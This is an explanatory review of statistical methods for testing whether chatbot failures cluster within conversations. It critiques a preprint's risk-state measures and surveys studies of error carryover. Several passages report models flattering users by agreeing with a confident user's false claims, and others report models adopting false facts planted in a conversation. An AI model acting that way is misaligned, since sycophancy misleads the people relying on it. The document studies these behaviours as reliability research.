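A report should define an error and give the number of claims per turn, the number and lengths of the conversations, and the details specific to each measure. It should state the labeller's sensitivity and specificity separately, what context the labeller had, and whether its mistakes cluster. Every estimate should have an uncertainty interval based on whole conversations.

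| Measure | Estimates | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | a and b, with the method of combining conversations | The same labels shuffled within each conversation |
| Dwell time | Mean run, distribution of run lengths and share of runs cut off | Mean run after the same shuffling |
| Ordered future risk | Risk for every state at every horizon, whether "exactly" or "within", and the number of turns with full follow-up | Risks among turns with equal follow-up, and the ratio that a and b imply if the states are clean and error |

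Where privacy allows, researchers should also publish the row of labels for each conversation. The labels contain none of the conversation's text, and other people can use them to recalculate a, b and the run lengths, or to try a different horizon.

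## What did the study that combined the three measures find?

Pendyala applied all three measures to one collection of conversations and concluded that chatbot failures are rarely isolated. According to the study, a conversation enters an unstable phase that lasts several turns, during which the chatbot is more likely to fail. The published effects are large, but the method that sorts turns into risk states would create much of the apparent persistence even from random data. The evidence is stronger for a modest ability to forecast failures over the next few turns.

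Pendyala posted the first version on 2 March 2026 and revised it on 9 and 19 March. The last revision added data, human checks of the labels and two test sets. It also changed the quality criteria and how the states are defined, so the 9 March version ("the earlier version") and the 19 March version ("the later version") are best read as two studies.

### From a reply to a risk state

The conversations in the later version come from a public collection of about 89,000 on the data-sharing site Kaggle. The chatbots were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI models now several generations old. This table's turns per conversation are calculated from the published totals.

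| Data | Conversations | Turns | Turns per conversation | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | 553 | 3,242 | 5.9 | 45.7% |
| Holdout A | 84 | 616 | 7.3 | 49.2% |
| Holdout B | 83 | 629 | 7.6 | 40.7% |

Pendyala used 60% of the primary conversations for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing. The two holdouts played no part in training. Some results come from a fourth set, called the disjoint held-out subset, but the preprint doesn't give its size.

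Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled each reply either "none", meaning acceptable, or as one of nine types of failure: hallucination, logical inconsistency, self-contradiction, non-answer, unsupported overclaim, incoherent reasoning, harmful or misleading guidance, severe incompleteness, or "other". Its instructions were to record a failure only if a reasonable expert would clearly call the reply defective, but it still labeled nearly half of all replies as failures. Human reviewers checked random samples and mostly agreed with the labels.

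A separate program produces the risk states in four steps. First, a simple text classifier estimates the probability that a reply fails each of seven criteria: relevance, directness, structured reasoning, justification, internal consistency, admitting uncertainty where needed, and completeness. Pendyala trained it on 1,158 replies, 234 of them synthetic. It uses the words and word pairs in the user's message and the reply, and markers such as "therefore", "perhaps" and "however". Adding up the seven probabilities gives the expected number of failed criteria. Factual accuracy isn't one of the criteria, because a program can't check it without outside knowledge.

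Second, the program compares recent replies with slightly older ones, using rolling windows that cover the latest three and the latest ten turns. If the expected number of failed criteria is 1 for each of seven replies and then 3 for each of the next three, the short window averages 3 and the long one 1.6, so the first feature, the mean shift, is 1.4. The second feature, burst, is the longest unbroken run of high-risk replies in the short window, divided by the window's length. The third is the largest mean shift among the individual criteria.

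Third, principal component analysis combines the three features into one instability index by finding the weighted sum that varies most. Fourth, k-means clustering groups the index values around three centres, giving the low-, intermediate- and high-risk states. Pendyala fixed all these settings on the training data and applied them unchanged to the other sets. He used failure labels to help decide which end of the index counts as unstable, but assigning a state to a new turn doesn't require them.

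The average conversation is shorter than the long window, and Pendyala doesn't state how the program treats turns before the tenth. If it averages whatever turns exist, both windows contain the same replies for the first three turns, so the first and third features are exactly zero during those turns. If it waits for ten turns, it probably discards most conversations.

### The four hypotheses

Pendyala tested four hypotheses, one for each measure and a fourth about whether instability rises before a failure.

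| Hypothesis | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| States persist | Transitions between states, against the counts expected if turns were independent | Chi-square from 91.64 to 486.15 (values above 9.5 are significant) |
| States last several turns | Mean run in each state, against 1.5 turns | Up to 3.76 turns, or 4.06 in a variant |
| Future risk is ordered | Failure within three turns of a low-, intermediate- or high-risk turn | 38.2%, 68.4% and 89.2% |
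| Instability rises before failure | The five turns before a failure, against the five turns before those | Index higher by 0.072 (p = 0.0067) |

For the second and third hypotheses, Pendyala reports results for "persistent-state" and "mixture-state" versions of the states but defines neither term. The methods section describes only one way to assign a turn to a single state, the clustering above.

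The first two hypotheses are about risk states, not failures. Pendyala had a failure label for every turn and could have calculated a, the chance of a failure after a clean turn, and b, the chance of a failure after another failure, but the preprint reports neither. It therefore tests only whether an averaged score of writing quality tends to stay in the same range, which is a much easier test to pass than whether failures tend to follow failures.

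### Persistence that averaging creates

In 1927 the Soviet statistician Eugen Slutsky took random numbers from a government lottery and replaced each with the sum of that number and the nine before it. The sums rose and fell in waves, and one stretch closely matched an index of British business cycles from 1855 to 1877. *The Meaning of Slutsky* (Mahon and Davies, 2009) explains that neighbouring sums share nine of their ten numbers, so they are correlated even though the lottery numbers are not. The lag-one correlation of the sums is 0.9.

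Pendyala's scores also come from overlapping windows. The earlier version reports the lag-one correlation of its instability score, so it is the better place to check how much the overlap matters. That score adds up three terms similar to the later features, but counts failures on five criteria: risk awareness, factual grounding, adversarial robustness, stakeholder sensitivity and revision readiness. The simplest term, the mean shift, is the average number of failed criteria over the latest s turns minus the average over the latest l turns.

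Suppose the number of failed criteria is noise, independent from turn to turn, with variance v. In the mean shift, each of the latest s turns has a weight of 1/s − 1/l, and each of the l − s turns before them has a weight of −1/l. The variance of the mean shift is v times the sum of the squared weights, which equals v(1/s − 1/l).

When the conversation moves on by one turn, only three things change. A new turn enters with weight 1/s − 1/l, one turn leaves the short window and loses 1/s, and one leaves the long window, which removes its −1/l. The variance of the change is therefore v[(1/s − 1/l)² + 1/s² + 1/l²]. For any series whose variance stays constant, the variance of the change from one step to the next is also 2(1 − r) times the variance of the series, where r is the lag-one correlation. Setting the two equal gives

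r = 1 − [(1/s − 1/l)² + 1/s² + 1/l²] / [2(1/s − 1/l)]

The middle column of the next table applies this formula, and the last column has the correlations that Pendyala published for the full score.

| Short and long window | Mean shift of independent noise | Published correlation, full score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 15 turns | 0.77 | 0.746 |
| 7 and 20 turns | 0.83 | 0.795 |
| 10 and 20 turns | 0.85 | 0.847 |

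The published correlations are no higher than noise would produce. Pendyala reports correlations from 0.60 to 0.85 for eleven pairs of windows, and the formula gives 0.62 to 0.85 for the same pairs. The other two terms of the score also use overlapping windows but needn't have exactly the same correlation, so the small differences mean little. These correlations therefore can't be used as evidence that the quality of replies is related from turn to turn, though they don't prove that it is independent either.

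Pendyala compared the correlations with those from 300 shuffles of the finished scores, and none came close to the observed values. But this test detects the overlap built into the windows. In the original order, neighbouring scores with a 15-turn window share 14 turns. After shuffling, most neighbours share far fewer turns or come from different conversations, so the correlation drops to about zero.

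The remedy is to shuffle the replies within each conversation before recalculating the windows and scores. Each shuffled series would then contain as much overlap as the real one. For windows of 5 and 15 turns, the baseline would be near 0.77 instead of zero, so a correlation of 0.746 would not stand out. Brain researchers have the same problem when they smooth their images across neighbouring points. Eklund, Andersson and Knutsson (2011), in *Fast Random Permutation Tests Enable Objective Evaluation of Methods*, conclude that the smoothing has to be repeated after every shuffle.

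Shuffling tests can also reject the hypothesis of zero lag-one correlation when it is true, if the values in a series depend on each other in some other way. *Permutation Testing for Dependence in Time Series* (2020) shows this and provides a corrected test. The correction wouldn't help with Pendyala's scores, though, because their lag-one correlation really is above zero. It is unclear whether that correlation comes from the chatbot or from the averaging.

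Psychologists have also misread this kind of test, in several studies reporting that attention switches rhythmically between objects a few times per second. *Putative rhythms in attentional switching can be explained by aperiodic temporal structure* (Brookshire, 2022) used simulations to show that the common tests for such rhythms give false positives when the data have non-rhythmic structure over time. Tests that separate rhythmic from non-rhythmic structure found no evidence of rhythms in the published datasets. Pendyala's "phases" need a similar test, one that a merely smooth series would fail.

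### Would random replies pass the later test?

The later version replaces the correlation with a chi-square test on the three states, but the states still come from overlapping windows. With windows of 3 and 10 turns, the mean shift has a lag-one correlation of 0.62 even for independent noise. The burst feature has a lag-one correlation of about 0.66 even if high-risk replies occur at random.

An example, also calculated here and not part of the preprint, shows how this affects the test. Each reply has a 30% chance of counting as high-risk, regardless of earlier replies. A turn is low-risk if none of the latest three replies is high-risk, intermediate if the longest run of high-risk replies among them is one, and high-risk if that run is two or three. These states use only the burst feature. Because neighbouring turns share two of their three replies, the chi-square value is about 0.51 times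 the number of transitions.

Holdout A has at most 532 transitions and Holdout B at most 546, so random replies sorted this way would give values of roughly 270 and 280. The published values are 91.64 and 126.75, so random replies sorted this way can deviate from independence two or three times as much as Pendyala's states do.

The largest value, 486.15 for the primary data, is harder to judge because it is unclear how many transitions it covers. If it covers all the primary conversations, it is 0.18 per transition, well below the example. If it covers only the 20% set aside for testing, it is about 0.9 per transition, which a three-turn window alone would not explain.

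Even then, the extra persistence might have little to do with quality. The classifier uses the words of both the user's message and the reply, and a conversation about one topic keeps using many of the same words. That alone would tend to keep the classifier's scores similar.

### How long do the states last?

The 1.5-turn baseline assumes that the states are equally common. The preprint doesn't report how common each state actually was, but the published runs are enough to test for clustering without those figures.

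If a state's runs average R turns, a share 1 − 1/R of its turns directly follow another turn in the same state. If the turns were in random order, this share could exceed the state's share of all turns only by chance. The three values of 1 − 1/R should therefore add up to no more than about 100%.

| Data | Low | Intermediate | High | Sum of 1 − 1/R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary, persistent-state | 2.27 | 3.59 | 3.76 | 201% |
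| Primary, mixture-state | 1.14 | 4.06 | 2.72 | 151% |
| Disjoint held-out subset | 1.03 | 2.86 | 2.39 | 126% |

The last column is calculated from the published runs. All three sums are above 100%, so Pendyala is right that the states last longer than they would under random assignment, although the 1.5-turn baseline doesn't establish this.

But averaging can do this too. In the example with random replies, conversations of seven turns would have mean runs of 2.5, 2.4 and 2.0 turns, and the sum would be 168%. Only the persistent-state version of the primary data exceeds that. Since Pendyala doesn't define this version, we can't tell whether its longer runs come from the chatbot or from an extra step that holds states steady.

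In the disjoint subset, runs of low-risk turns averaged 1.03 turns, so only about 3% of low-risk turns came after another low-risk turn. Unless low-risk turns were extremely rare, random order would produce more persistence than this. A chi-square test doesn't distinguish a state that conversations stay in from one they leave immediately, because both make the observed counts differ from the expected ones. Some of this subset's chi-square value of 200.35 may therefore come from how quickly conversations left the low-risk state.

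The longest runs averaged 4.06 turns, about two thirds of an average primary conversation, so many of them must have ended only because the conversation did. Conversations this short have little room to enter a phase and leave it, so a "phase" is hard to distinguish from a conversation that was worse throughout.

### Three levels of risk, or two?

The preprint's central claim is the ordering of future risk. Measuring this ordering requires the failure labels, unlike measuring the persistence of the states. The table shows some of the published risks.

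| Data | Horizon | Low | Intermediate | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary, persistent-state | 3 turns | 38.2% | 68.4% | 89.2% | 2.33 |
| Primary, mixture-state | 3 turns | 43.7% | 78.2% | 79.4% | 1.82 |
| Primary | 7 turns | 49.7% | 81.3% | 81.6% | 1.64 |
| Disjoint subset | 5 turns | 52.3% | 65.5% | 65.6% | 1.25 |
| Disjoint subset | 10 turns | 56.8% | 70.3% | 73.6% | 1.30 |
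| Holdout A | 1 turn | 28.0% | 45.5% | 47.6% | 1.70 |
| Holdout A | 20 turns | 52.0% | 75.6% | 77.4% | 1.49 |

Only the first row has three clearly separate levels of risk. In the others, the intermediate and high states are between 0.1 and 3.3 percentage points apart. Even if turns were independent and these two states each had 200 of Holdout A's turns, a difference of 2.1 points would have a standard error of about 5. Most of the evidence therefore supports two levels of risk, one for low-risk turns and one for all the others.

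The separation between the states is also weaker outside the primary data. In the primary data, the highest ratio was 2.76, at a horizon of one turn. In Holdout B, the states didn't differ significantly at one turn, and the ratio was 1.19 at ten turns and 1.27 at 20.

Pendyala repeated the whole procedure with ten random divisions of the conversations, and the mean ratio rose to about 1.36 at the longest horizon. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on one particular division. But the repetitions reuse the same conversations, so they aren't independent replications.

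### Horizons longer than the conversations

Pendyala considers the ordering clearest at moderate and longer horizons, and explains this by a "vulnerability window" in which an unstable conversation may not break down until a later, more demanding question. However, the ratio falls as the horizon grows in the primary data and Holdout A, and rises only in the disjoint subset and Holdout B.

The four long horizons in Holdout B also provide less evidence than four independent tests would. The ordering held at 10, 13, 15 and 20 turns, but any turn with ten or fewer turns after it has the same outcome at all four horizons. Conversations in this set average 7.6 turns, so nearly all the change between 10 and 20 turns must come from a few long ones.

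Short conversations can greatly lower the measured risk of failure within 20 turns. In Holdout A, the risk of failure at the next turn after a low-risk turn was 28%. If it stayed at 28% and every conversation lasted long enough, the risk within 20 turns would be over 99%. The published figure is 52%, probably because most conversations ended long before then, though some may also have had few failures throughout.

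Pendyala doesn't state how the analysis treats conversations that end before the horizon. The one-turn risks in Holdout A are 28.0%, 45.5% and 47.6%. Their average should be close to the 49.2% failure rate of the same data, but all three are lower. Either first turns, which no earlier turn can predict, failed unusually often, or the program counted the last turn of each conversation as a turn not followed by a failure. In the second case, a state that tends to occur late in conversations would look safer than it is because it has less follow-up.

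An additional test on moves between states has a similar problem. Failures followed within three turns of 88.9% of upward moves to a riskier state and 69.8% of other turns, a ratio of 1.27. But Pendyala also reports 77.6% for turns with no change of state and 73.3% for downward moves. A group made up of those two can't have a rate of 69.8%. It must contain other turns as well, most likely the first turns of conversations, which have no previous state. Compared only with turns where the state stayed the same, the ratio for upward moves is 1.15. (The rates after upward moves at three, five and seven turns would fit 40, 41 and 42 failures out of 45 turns, so this result may also depend on very few cases.)

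### Does instability rise before a failure?

The fourth hypothesis is meant to rule out the possibility that some conversations are just worse than others. Pendyala compared the five turns before each failure with the five turns before those, in the same conversation, and found a mean rise of 0.072 across 312 pairs of windows. Only one in 150 random shuffles would be expected to produce a rise at least that large.

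Comparing windows within the same conversation is a good idea, because a conversation that is equally bad throughout would not show a rise. But Pendyala didn't make the same comparison for clean turns. If the index tends to rise during a conversation for any reason, the later window will be higher before clean turns too. Shuffling doesn't solve this, because it removes a general upward trend along with any other pattern over time.

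The index may well have such a trend built in. If the program averages whatever turns are available, the feature that measures the largest rise in any criterion is zero for the first three turns. After that it is positive on average even for random replies, because the largest of seven random differences is usually above zero. For a failure at turn 11, the earlier window covers turns 1 to 5, so it would include those zeros.

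It is also unclear whether the rise comes before the failures begin. Nearly half of all turns in the primary data were failures, so a window of five turns "before failure" would contain about two other failures on average. A rise in that window could reflect failures that had already happened. Looking only at the first failure in each conversation would avoid this, but a full pair of windows requires ten earlier turns, and few conversations would go that long without a failure.

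The rise of 0.072 is also small, at most about 7% of a standard deviation. Each of the three features has a standard deviation of 1 in the training data, so with the usual scaling their first principal component has a standard deviation of at least 1.

### Does any of this apply to hallucinations?

The earlier version looked at hallucinations separately and found no significant effect. Its data covered 1,994 turns from 237 conversations, including 588 failures, 158 of them hallucinations. Pendyala compared the quarter of turns with the highest instability scores to the quarter with the lowest. For failures of any kind within five turns, the ratio of the two risks ranged from 1.11 to 1.58, depending on the windows. For hallucinations, it was near or below 1 with every pair of windows.

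This doesn't prove that instability and hallucinations are unrelated. With the longest windows, only 542 turns were eligible, so the two groups had about 135 turns each. Even if those turns were independent, the test would usually have missed a 30% increase in the risk of hallucination. But the estimates don't suggest an increase, so there is no sign of a real effect that the sample was too small to confirm.

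The 58% increase in failures that Pendyala gives in the abstract has weak support too. It is the highest of eleven results and is based on 542 turns from only 22 conversations. Pendyala calculated the published interval of 1.30 to 1.92 as if the turns were independent. If the correlation between turns in the same conversation were 0.3, the value guessed in the previous section, the interval would be roughly 0.9 to 2.8.

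The later version combines all nine kinds of failure and gives no results for hallucinations alone. Its signal also seems better suited to detecting the other kinds. Relevance and directness are close to the opposite of a non-answer, while completeness and consistency are the opposites of severe incompleteness and self-contradiction. A false reply that is relevant, well organised and complete could meet all seven criteria. The reported pattern could therefore come mostly from conversations in which the chatbot kept giving evasive or unfinished answers.

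### The forecast over the next few turns

Pendyala acknowledges several limits. The conversations come from one public collection and one family of models, and the signal is a stand-in computed from the surface of the text. The study is observational, so it can't identify causes, and the states depend on modelling choices. Pendyala describes the states as a statistical signature of unreliable behaviour, not something inside the model.

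The most convincing result is that the instability signal, without using the states, predicted failures within three turns with an ROC–AUC of 0.806 on the primary test data. This is the chance that a randomly chosen turn with a failure ahead scores higher than a randomly chosen turn without one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Averaging over past replies can't produce this result by itself, because the failures come later and a different model labelled them.

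Pendyala also reports a PR–AUC of 0.912, which summarises what share of alarms are correct at different levels of sensitivity. Random scores get a PR–AUC about equal to the share of turns with a failure ahead, and Pendyala's shuffled comparison gives 0.518. But in the test of upward moves, about 70% or more of the turns in every group had a failure within three turns. If that share also applies to the forecast, random scores would reach about 0.7. The ROC–AUC is the safer figure because it doesn't depend on this share.

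Some of the 0.806 probably comes from telling bad conversations from good ones, and some may come from turns near the end of a conversation, which have less time left for a failure. The second problem affects short horizons least. Runs of labelling mistakes could also have raised the figure.

In the re-analysis that allows for correlation within conversations, burst predicted failure at the next turn (p = 0.006) as well as within three turns. The coefficient was 0.18 at both horizons, so each unit of burst multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.2. That would raise a 50% risk to about 54.5%. One unit is a typical difference between turns if Pendyala used the standardised feature; otherwise it is the full range, from no high-risk replies in the short window to only high-risk ones.

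## Do earlier errors cause later ones?

Two main explanations could account for why a chatbot's errors cluster. One is carryover, where a wrong answer makes the next answer more likely to be wrong, perhaps because the model builds on it. The other is that some conversations are harder throughout, so their errors cluster even though none of them causes another. Economists have the same problem with unemployment. People who have been out of work are more likely to be out of work again, either because unemployment damages their prospects or because their prospects were worse all along. James Heckman called the first explanation state dependence and the second heterogeneity.

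If earlier errors cause later ones, a user who deletes or corrects a wrong answer should get a more reliable answer next. But if the chatbot is wrong because it has too little information about an obscure museum, correcting the closing day won't improve its other answers about the museum.

### Persistence without any carryover

Suppose a chatbot makes errors in 10% of its replies in one half of its conversations and 50% in the other half. Within a conversation, an error in one reply doesn't change the chance of an error in the next. The table covers 1,000 transitions from each kind of conversation.

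| Conversations | Turns with an error | Next turn also has an error | Clean turns | Next turn has an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 10 (10%) | 900 | 90 (10%) |
| Hard | 500 | 250 (50%) | 500 | 250 (50%) |
| Pooled | 600 | 260 (43%) | 1,400 | 340 (24%) |

Within each kind of conversation, the previous turn makes no difference. Yet in the pooled data, b is 0.43 and a is 0.24, so the lag-one correlation is 0.19 and the trace is 1.19. That is more persistence than Simhi and colleagues found for trivia errors, and none of it comes from earlier errors causing later ones.

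If turns are independent within each conversation, the lag-one correlation between errors is the variance of error rates across conversations divided by p(1 − p), where p is the average error rate. This is because the chance that two neighbouring turns both have errors is the average of the squared error rates, and subtracting p² from it leaves the variance. In the example, the correlation is 0.04/0.21.

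For the TriviaQA conversations, which have an error rate of 36% and a correlation of 0.12, the formula gives a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points. Error rates of 20% in half the conversations and 53% in the other half would produce that spread. Conversations about different trivia topics could easily differ that much.

### Chains of similar questions

Simhi and colleagues built their conversations from existing collections of questions, using a framework called History-Echoes. They took up to 5,000 questions from each collection and used a small language model to turn each question and its answer into a list of numbers representing their meaning. They then built a chain by starting from a random question and repeatedly adding the most similar unused one. Each conversation was a stretch of consecutive questions from this chain, so its questions covered related topics. They ran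 100 conversations from each collection with each of three open models, Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.1-8B.

The framework covers refusals and flattery as well as factual errors. A flattering model goes along with the user's doubt when the user offers the right answer hesitantly, or with the user's mistake when the user confidently insists on a wrong one. Factual errors persisted least, with traces of 1.12 and 1.13, compared with nearly 1.6 for refusals.

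Two commercial models, since replaced by newer ones, gave similar results for facts. On Natural Questions, the trace was 1.14 for GPT-5 and 1.10 for Claude Opus 4.5. On TriviaQA, it was 1.02 and 1.04. A hundred conversations contain about 1,900 transitions, so independent turns would often produce a trace 0.02 away from 1. The TriviaQA result for GPT-5 could therefore be chance.

We can't tell from these traces whether earlier errors cause later ones or whether the conversations simply differ from one another. Such differences are likely because the conversations were built with similar questions next to each other, and similar questions are probably similar in difficulty too. A model that knows little about 1950s cricket will get several cricket questions wrong in a row, whether or not it can see its earlier answers.

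The small extra effect that Simhi and colleagues found for older turns doesn't settle whether earlier errors cause later ones either, because the mixture of easy and hard conversations also produces one. A calculation for that mixture gives a gap of 19 percentage points for the latest turn, 9 for the turn before it and 2 for the one before that. Older turns add information because they help identify whether a conversation is easy or hard.

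### What shuffling the questions removes

Shuffling the questions removed the persistence of errors on Natural Questions and nearly all of it on TriviaQA, where the trace fell to 1.01.

Simhi and colleagues interpret this to mean that changing the topic removes the carryover. The numbers also fit another interpretation, that there was little carryover in the first place. Random order spreads hard questions evenly across conversations, which removes most of the differences between conversations and, with them, the persistence those differences create.

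The shuffling result is evidence against one kind of carryover, in which a model might continue a pattern of its own earlier mistakes whatever the subject. That effect should persist when the topic changes, but for trivia errors, almost no link between earlier and later mistakes remained after shuffling. With this many transitions, an effect of more than a few percentage points would probably have shown up.

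### The same question after a right or a wrong answer

The most informative test in the study, run only on Llama-3.1-8B, holds the question fixed. Simhi and colleagues cut each dataset to 200 questions so that the same question appeared in several conversations. They then compared the results for questions that had followed an error in one conversation and an error-free answer in another. If question difficulty explains all the persistence, the previous answer should make no difference.

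The two row labels in the published table appear to be swapped. On Natural Questions, the row labelled as staying clean has 74% and the row labelled as staying in error has 29%. In the main experiment, the averages over three models were 38% for staying clean and 74% for staying in error. Swapping the labels brings the results for facts and flattery close to those of the main experiment, but the results for refusals still don't match well. The trace is the sum of the two rows, so it doesn't depend on the labels. It is about 1.03 for both sets of factual questions.

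The next table compares the three tests. Each number is b − a in percentage points, calculated from the published figures.

| Behaviour | Related questions | Shuffled questions | Same question (Llama only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors, Natural Questions | 13 | 0 | 3 |
| Errors, TriviaQA | 12 | 1 | 3 |
| Refusals, SORRY-Bench | 57 | 9 | 17 |
| Refusals, Do-Not-Answer | 59 | 4 | 5 |
| Flattery, user right but unsure | 33 | 12 | 20 |
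| Flattery, user wrong but confident | 14 | 6 | 13 |

Holding the question fixed removes about three quarters of the persistence of factual errors, though the comparison is rough because the first column averages three models and the last has only one. The persistence of refusals shrinks by a similar share or more, so most of it seems to come from putting similar requests next to each other. The persistence of flattery towards a confident user hardly shrinks, so a model that has just agreed with one false claim does seem more likely to agree with the next.

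Even the remaining 3 points for facts may be noise. Simhi and colleagues give no error bars for this test, but the percentages for Natural Questions, 74.36 and 29.06, match 87 and 34 cases out of 117. If those were the counts, and the labels are indeed swapped, the model made 87 errors after an error and 83 after a clean answer, a difference of only four answers. For TriviaQA, the smallest counts that fit are 12 errors after an error and 11 after a clean answer, out of 37 each. These counts are inferred from the percentages, and larger multiples would also fit.

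The comparison isn't randomised either. The models always chose their most likely next word, so Llama could only answer the previous question differently if something earlier in the conversation was different. That earlier text might have influenced both that answer and the next one.

There is good evidence that the conversation history changes some answers. In the conversations with related topics, 14% of the Natural Questions items that came up more than once got a right answer in one conversation and a wrong one in another, as did 9% of those from TriviaQA. But the history can turn a wrong answer into a right one as well as the reverse, so these changes don't necessarily make errors persist.

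### Angles inside the model

Simhi and colleagues also looked for persistence inside the open models. While processing text, a model represents each word as a long list of numbers, which one can picture as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. (Researchers call these lists hidden states, but they are unrelated to the hidden states of a Markov model.) The team recorded the arrow at the first word of every answer, in a layer 85% of the way through the model. They averaged the arrows separately for turns with and without a given behaviour, then measured the angle between the two averages.

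The angle was 6 to 14 degrees for factual errors, 15 to 28 for flattery and 34 to 67 for refusals. Larger angles went with higher traces across the 18 combinations of model and dataset (rank correlation 0.78). Simhi and colleagues call this a geometric trap, in which the model has further to turn before its behaviour can change.

The shuffled conversations are a problem for this idea. In Llama, the angle for refusals on SORRY-Bench was 67 degrees with related requests and 69 degrees with shuffled ones. The angles in the other models barely changed either, while the average trace fell from 1.57 to 1.09. If the angle kept a model refusing, shuffling the requests shouldn't have made it so much easier for the model to stop. The angle seems to reflect how distinctly a model represents the decision to refuse, whatever came earlier in the conversation.

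A second measurement is how far a model's arrow rotated when the model went from a clean turn to an error or back. On average, it rotated only 48% to 71% of the full angle. One explanation is that the arrow still partly reflects the previous turn. Another is that conversations switch between clean turns and errors most often when their questions are borderline, and borderline questions put the arrow somewhere in the middle whatever the previous turn was. The study acknowledges that its results don't strictly demonstrate causality.

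### Putting errors into the conversation

Researchers who choose where the errors go don't have to worry that some conversations were harder than others. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, using a deliberately repetitive task. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of many five-letter words. At every turn the user names a word, and the model has to look up its number and add it to a running total.

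An early mistake would make every later total wrong, which would look like perfect persistence. To avoid this, Sinha and colleagues scored each update separately, so adding 12 to a wrong total counts as correct if the result is 12 higher. They then replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

Accuracy fell steadily as the share of errors in the history rose. The team calls this self-conditioning. Bigger models didn't escape it. Models with over 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when every earlier reply was correct, but got worse as the errors increased. Limiting a smaller model, Gemma 3 12B, to its most recent turns improved its performance, as one would expect if old mistakes were part of the problem. (That only works when the old turns contain nothing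 the model needs.)

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier reply was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those replies, which may be why.

This is good evidence that errors in a conversation can cause more errors, but weaker evidence that factual errors do so. The task repeats one operation a hundred times in the same format, so a history full of wrong totals gives the model many examples of wrong answers to copy. A conversation that moves from museums to trains has no such pattern.

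Sinha and colleagues looked for the same effect in more realistic work by reading descriptions of AI agents' failed runs. They estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. But an agent may keep repeating a mistake just because it can't do the task.

In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a more direct kind of influence. They gave models a problem and one or two incorrect attempts at it, and told them to check the attempts before solving the problem themselves. The 11 models included several that reason at length. The problems covered contest mathematics, science, general knowledge, code and puzzles.

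The results depend heavily on the model. On the four sets of contest problems, one wrong attempt lowered GPT-OSS-20B's average score from 51% to 18%. GPT-5's average fell from 86% to 83%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 96% to 94%. (These are simple averages of the published scores.) The study kept only problems that strong open models solved some of the time but not always, so the drops over all problems would probably be smaller.

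Cheng and colleagues also tried telling the models that the attempt was wrong and shouldn't be copied, but accuracy still fell on most tests. Results from the Game of 24 show that the models kept parts of the attempt's structure, though they didn't repeat it word for word. In this game, a player combines four numbers into 24 using arithmetic, and a solution can be drawn as a tree of operations. Even with the warning, models that had seen a wrong attempt produced trees closer to it than they did without seeing one.

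Reasoning protected models in the running-total task but not here, probably because a model adding up numbers can ignore its old answers, while Cheng and colleagues' instructions make the model read the wrong attempt closely. Their experiment is closest to a user asking a chatbot to try again. It doesn't measure what happens when the user moves on to another question.

### False claims that stay in the conversation

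Carryover can also mean that the same false claim comes back, as with the false references that recur in HalluHard's conversations. To study this kind of persistence, a researcher can plant a false claim and check whether it reappears later.

In *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, Wang (2026) planted several kinds of content in conversations, including false facts (such as the Eiffel Tower being in Lyon) and preferences (such as always recommending Python). The user then talked about other things, and at intervals asked a question that would reveal whether the model had adopted the planted content. Another model judged the replies, because a keyword search can't distinguish "it's in Lyon" from "it's not in Lyon".

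GPT-4o-mini didn't adopt the false facts at the start or after 20 turns. Llama-3.1-8B rejected them throughout a shorter, 10-turn test. Two small Qwen models built for programming rejected them at first but repeated them in all five runs by turn 20. The preferences lasted all 20 turns in the three models tested that long.

Five runs out of five is compatible with a true rate as low as 57%. The result is still interesting because the false facts appeared late, so a researcher who checked only the first reply would have concluded that the Qwen models were immune. The claims were planted, though, and a model may treat an instruction differently from a mistake it made itself.

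Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Shadows in the Attention*, added partly flawed or misleading snippets to questions about common misconceptions for 15 rounds and reported that hallucinations became more frequent. This is much weaker evidence, because the measured rates started at about 78% to 94%, which left little room for an increase. The published scores also look wrong. From the seventh round on, three models have exactly the same average similarity to the reference answers, 0.8228 with partly flawed snippets and 0.8119 with misleading ones. Answers from different models would not normally get identical averages, so the program may have been scoring the snippets along with the answers.

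### Snowballing inside one answer

Researchers discussed carryover within single answers before most of this work on conversations. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection via Future Context* (2025) discusses the snowball effect, which Zhang and colleagues described in 2023. A model that begins its answer to a yes-or-no question with "yes" tends to go on to support that answer, even if it is wrong. This kind of carryover is easy to understand because a model writes one word at a time and can't go back to change the first one.

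The 2025 study used passages written by GPT-3 that people had labelled sentence by sentence. Sentences were more likely to be false after an earlier false one, even several sentences later. As with pooled conversations, this doesn't show that earlier errors caused later ones, because GPT-3 would get many sentences wrong in a passage about someone it knew little about, even if no error led to another.

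*Reliability Scales Inversely*, a study from July 2026, checked individual claims in long answers from models of different sizes. In a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. The ratio rose to 1.71 in a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters.

Errors clustered more in the 8-billion-parameter model than in the smallest model, although the larger model made fewer of them. The ratio alone could be misleading, because the smallest model had little room to get worse: it was wrong 74% of the time even after a supported claim, compared with 29% for the larger model. But the gap in percentage points was also wider. An error was about 21 points more likely after another error than after a supported claim in the larger model, and about 6 points more likely in the smallest (calculated from the published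 ratios and rates).

To account for difficult topics, the study repeated the comparison using only answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, and the effect remained. This only partly solves the problem, because an answer with one unsupported claim in ten and an answer with nine in ten both qualify. Suppose each answer has ten claims, the error rate is 10% in half of the answers and 50% in the other half, and earlier errors have no effect on later ones. The ratio is then 1.78 over all answers and 1.34 over the mixed ones, still well above 1.

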